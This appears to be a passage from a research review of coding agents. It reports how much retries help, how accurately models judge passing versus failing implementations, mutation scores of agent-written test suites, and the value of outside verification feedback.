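Retrying helped some agents much more than others. GPT-6 Astra completed 53% of chains per attempt and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51%, but given eight attempts, GPT-6 Astra completed 64% of chains at least once and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 78%. GLM-5.3-Flash would therefore benefit more from a reviewer that could pick out the successful attempt.

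Cuadron and Gupta tried using the models as reviewers. Each model judged 1,090 pairs of implementations. Both implementations in a pair came from the same agent, but one had passed the hidden tests and the other had failed. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. On average, their judgements were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
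|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten, but if half of the patches are correct, keeping only those it accepts raises the share of correct ones to just 54%.

This test was unusually hard because an agent had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so the obvious mistakes that agents catch themselves were missing. Language models wrote the task descriptions, and people haven't yet reviewed them, so some implementations may have failed over details that the descriptions left out. Agents are probably better than 53% at judging an ordinary mix of patches, which would fit the better results with rubrics on SWE-bench.

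Agents also struggle to write tests that catch such mistakes. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had six agents write test suites for 165 applications from a detailed description of each. The researchers then ran the suites on mutants, which are copies of the application that each break one requirement. The mutation score is the share of mutants that at least one valid test detects.

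Claude Opus 5 had the highest mutation score, at 55.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 50.1%. The other four agents scored below 40%. This wasn't because they misunderstood the descriptions, since 88% of their tests were valid on average and the best agents' own implementations passed over 90% of the reference tests. In one example, a search command should accept several files, but the mutant ignores the second. Opus caught the fault by testing with two files, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one.

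The mutants are deliberately subtle, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test, so we can't infer from the scores what share of ordinary bugs the agents would miss. The overlap in the agents' misses may be more informative. Combining the suites by Opus, Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised the share of detected mutants only from 54% to 59%. If their misses had been independent, the combined suite would have caught about 82%. A second agent's tests are therefore likely to miss many of the same faults as the first's.

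Invalid tests are also a problem. If 88% of individual tests are valid, all the tests in a suite of ten would be valid only about 28% of the time, assuming independent errors. In a separate experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, four models wrote test suites from the task descriptions, and only 30–56% of the suites accepted the developers' correct code. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that a test with the wrong expected result can misdirect a repair. Mehta found no overall benefit from making GPT-5 write a failing test before editing. The resolve rate was 44.4% without this step and 44.0% with it.

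A correct verdict from outside helps much more. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that verification had failed and allowed one repair after each failed request, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, one round of naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that the code was wrong. Even after eight rounds of the less specific feedback, more than 40% of the failed requests remained unfixed.
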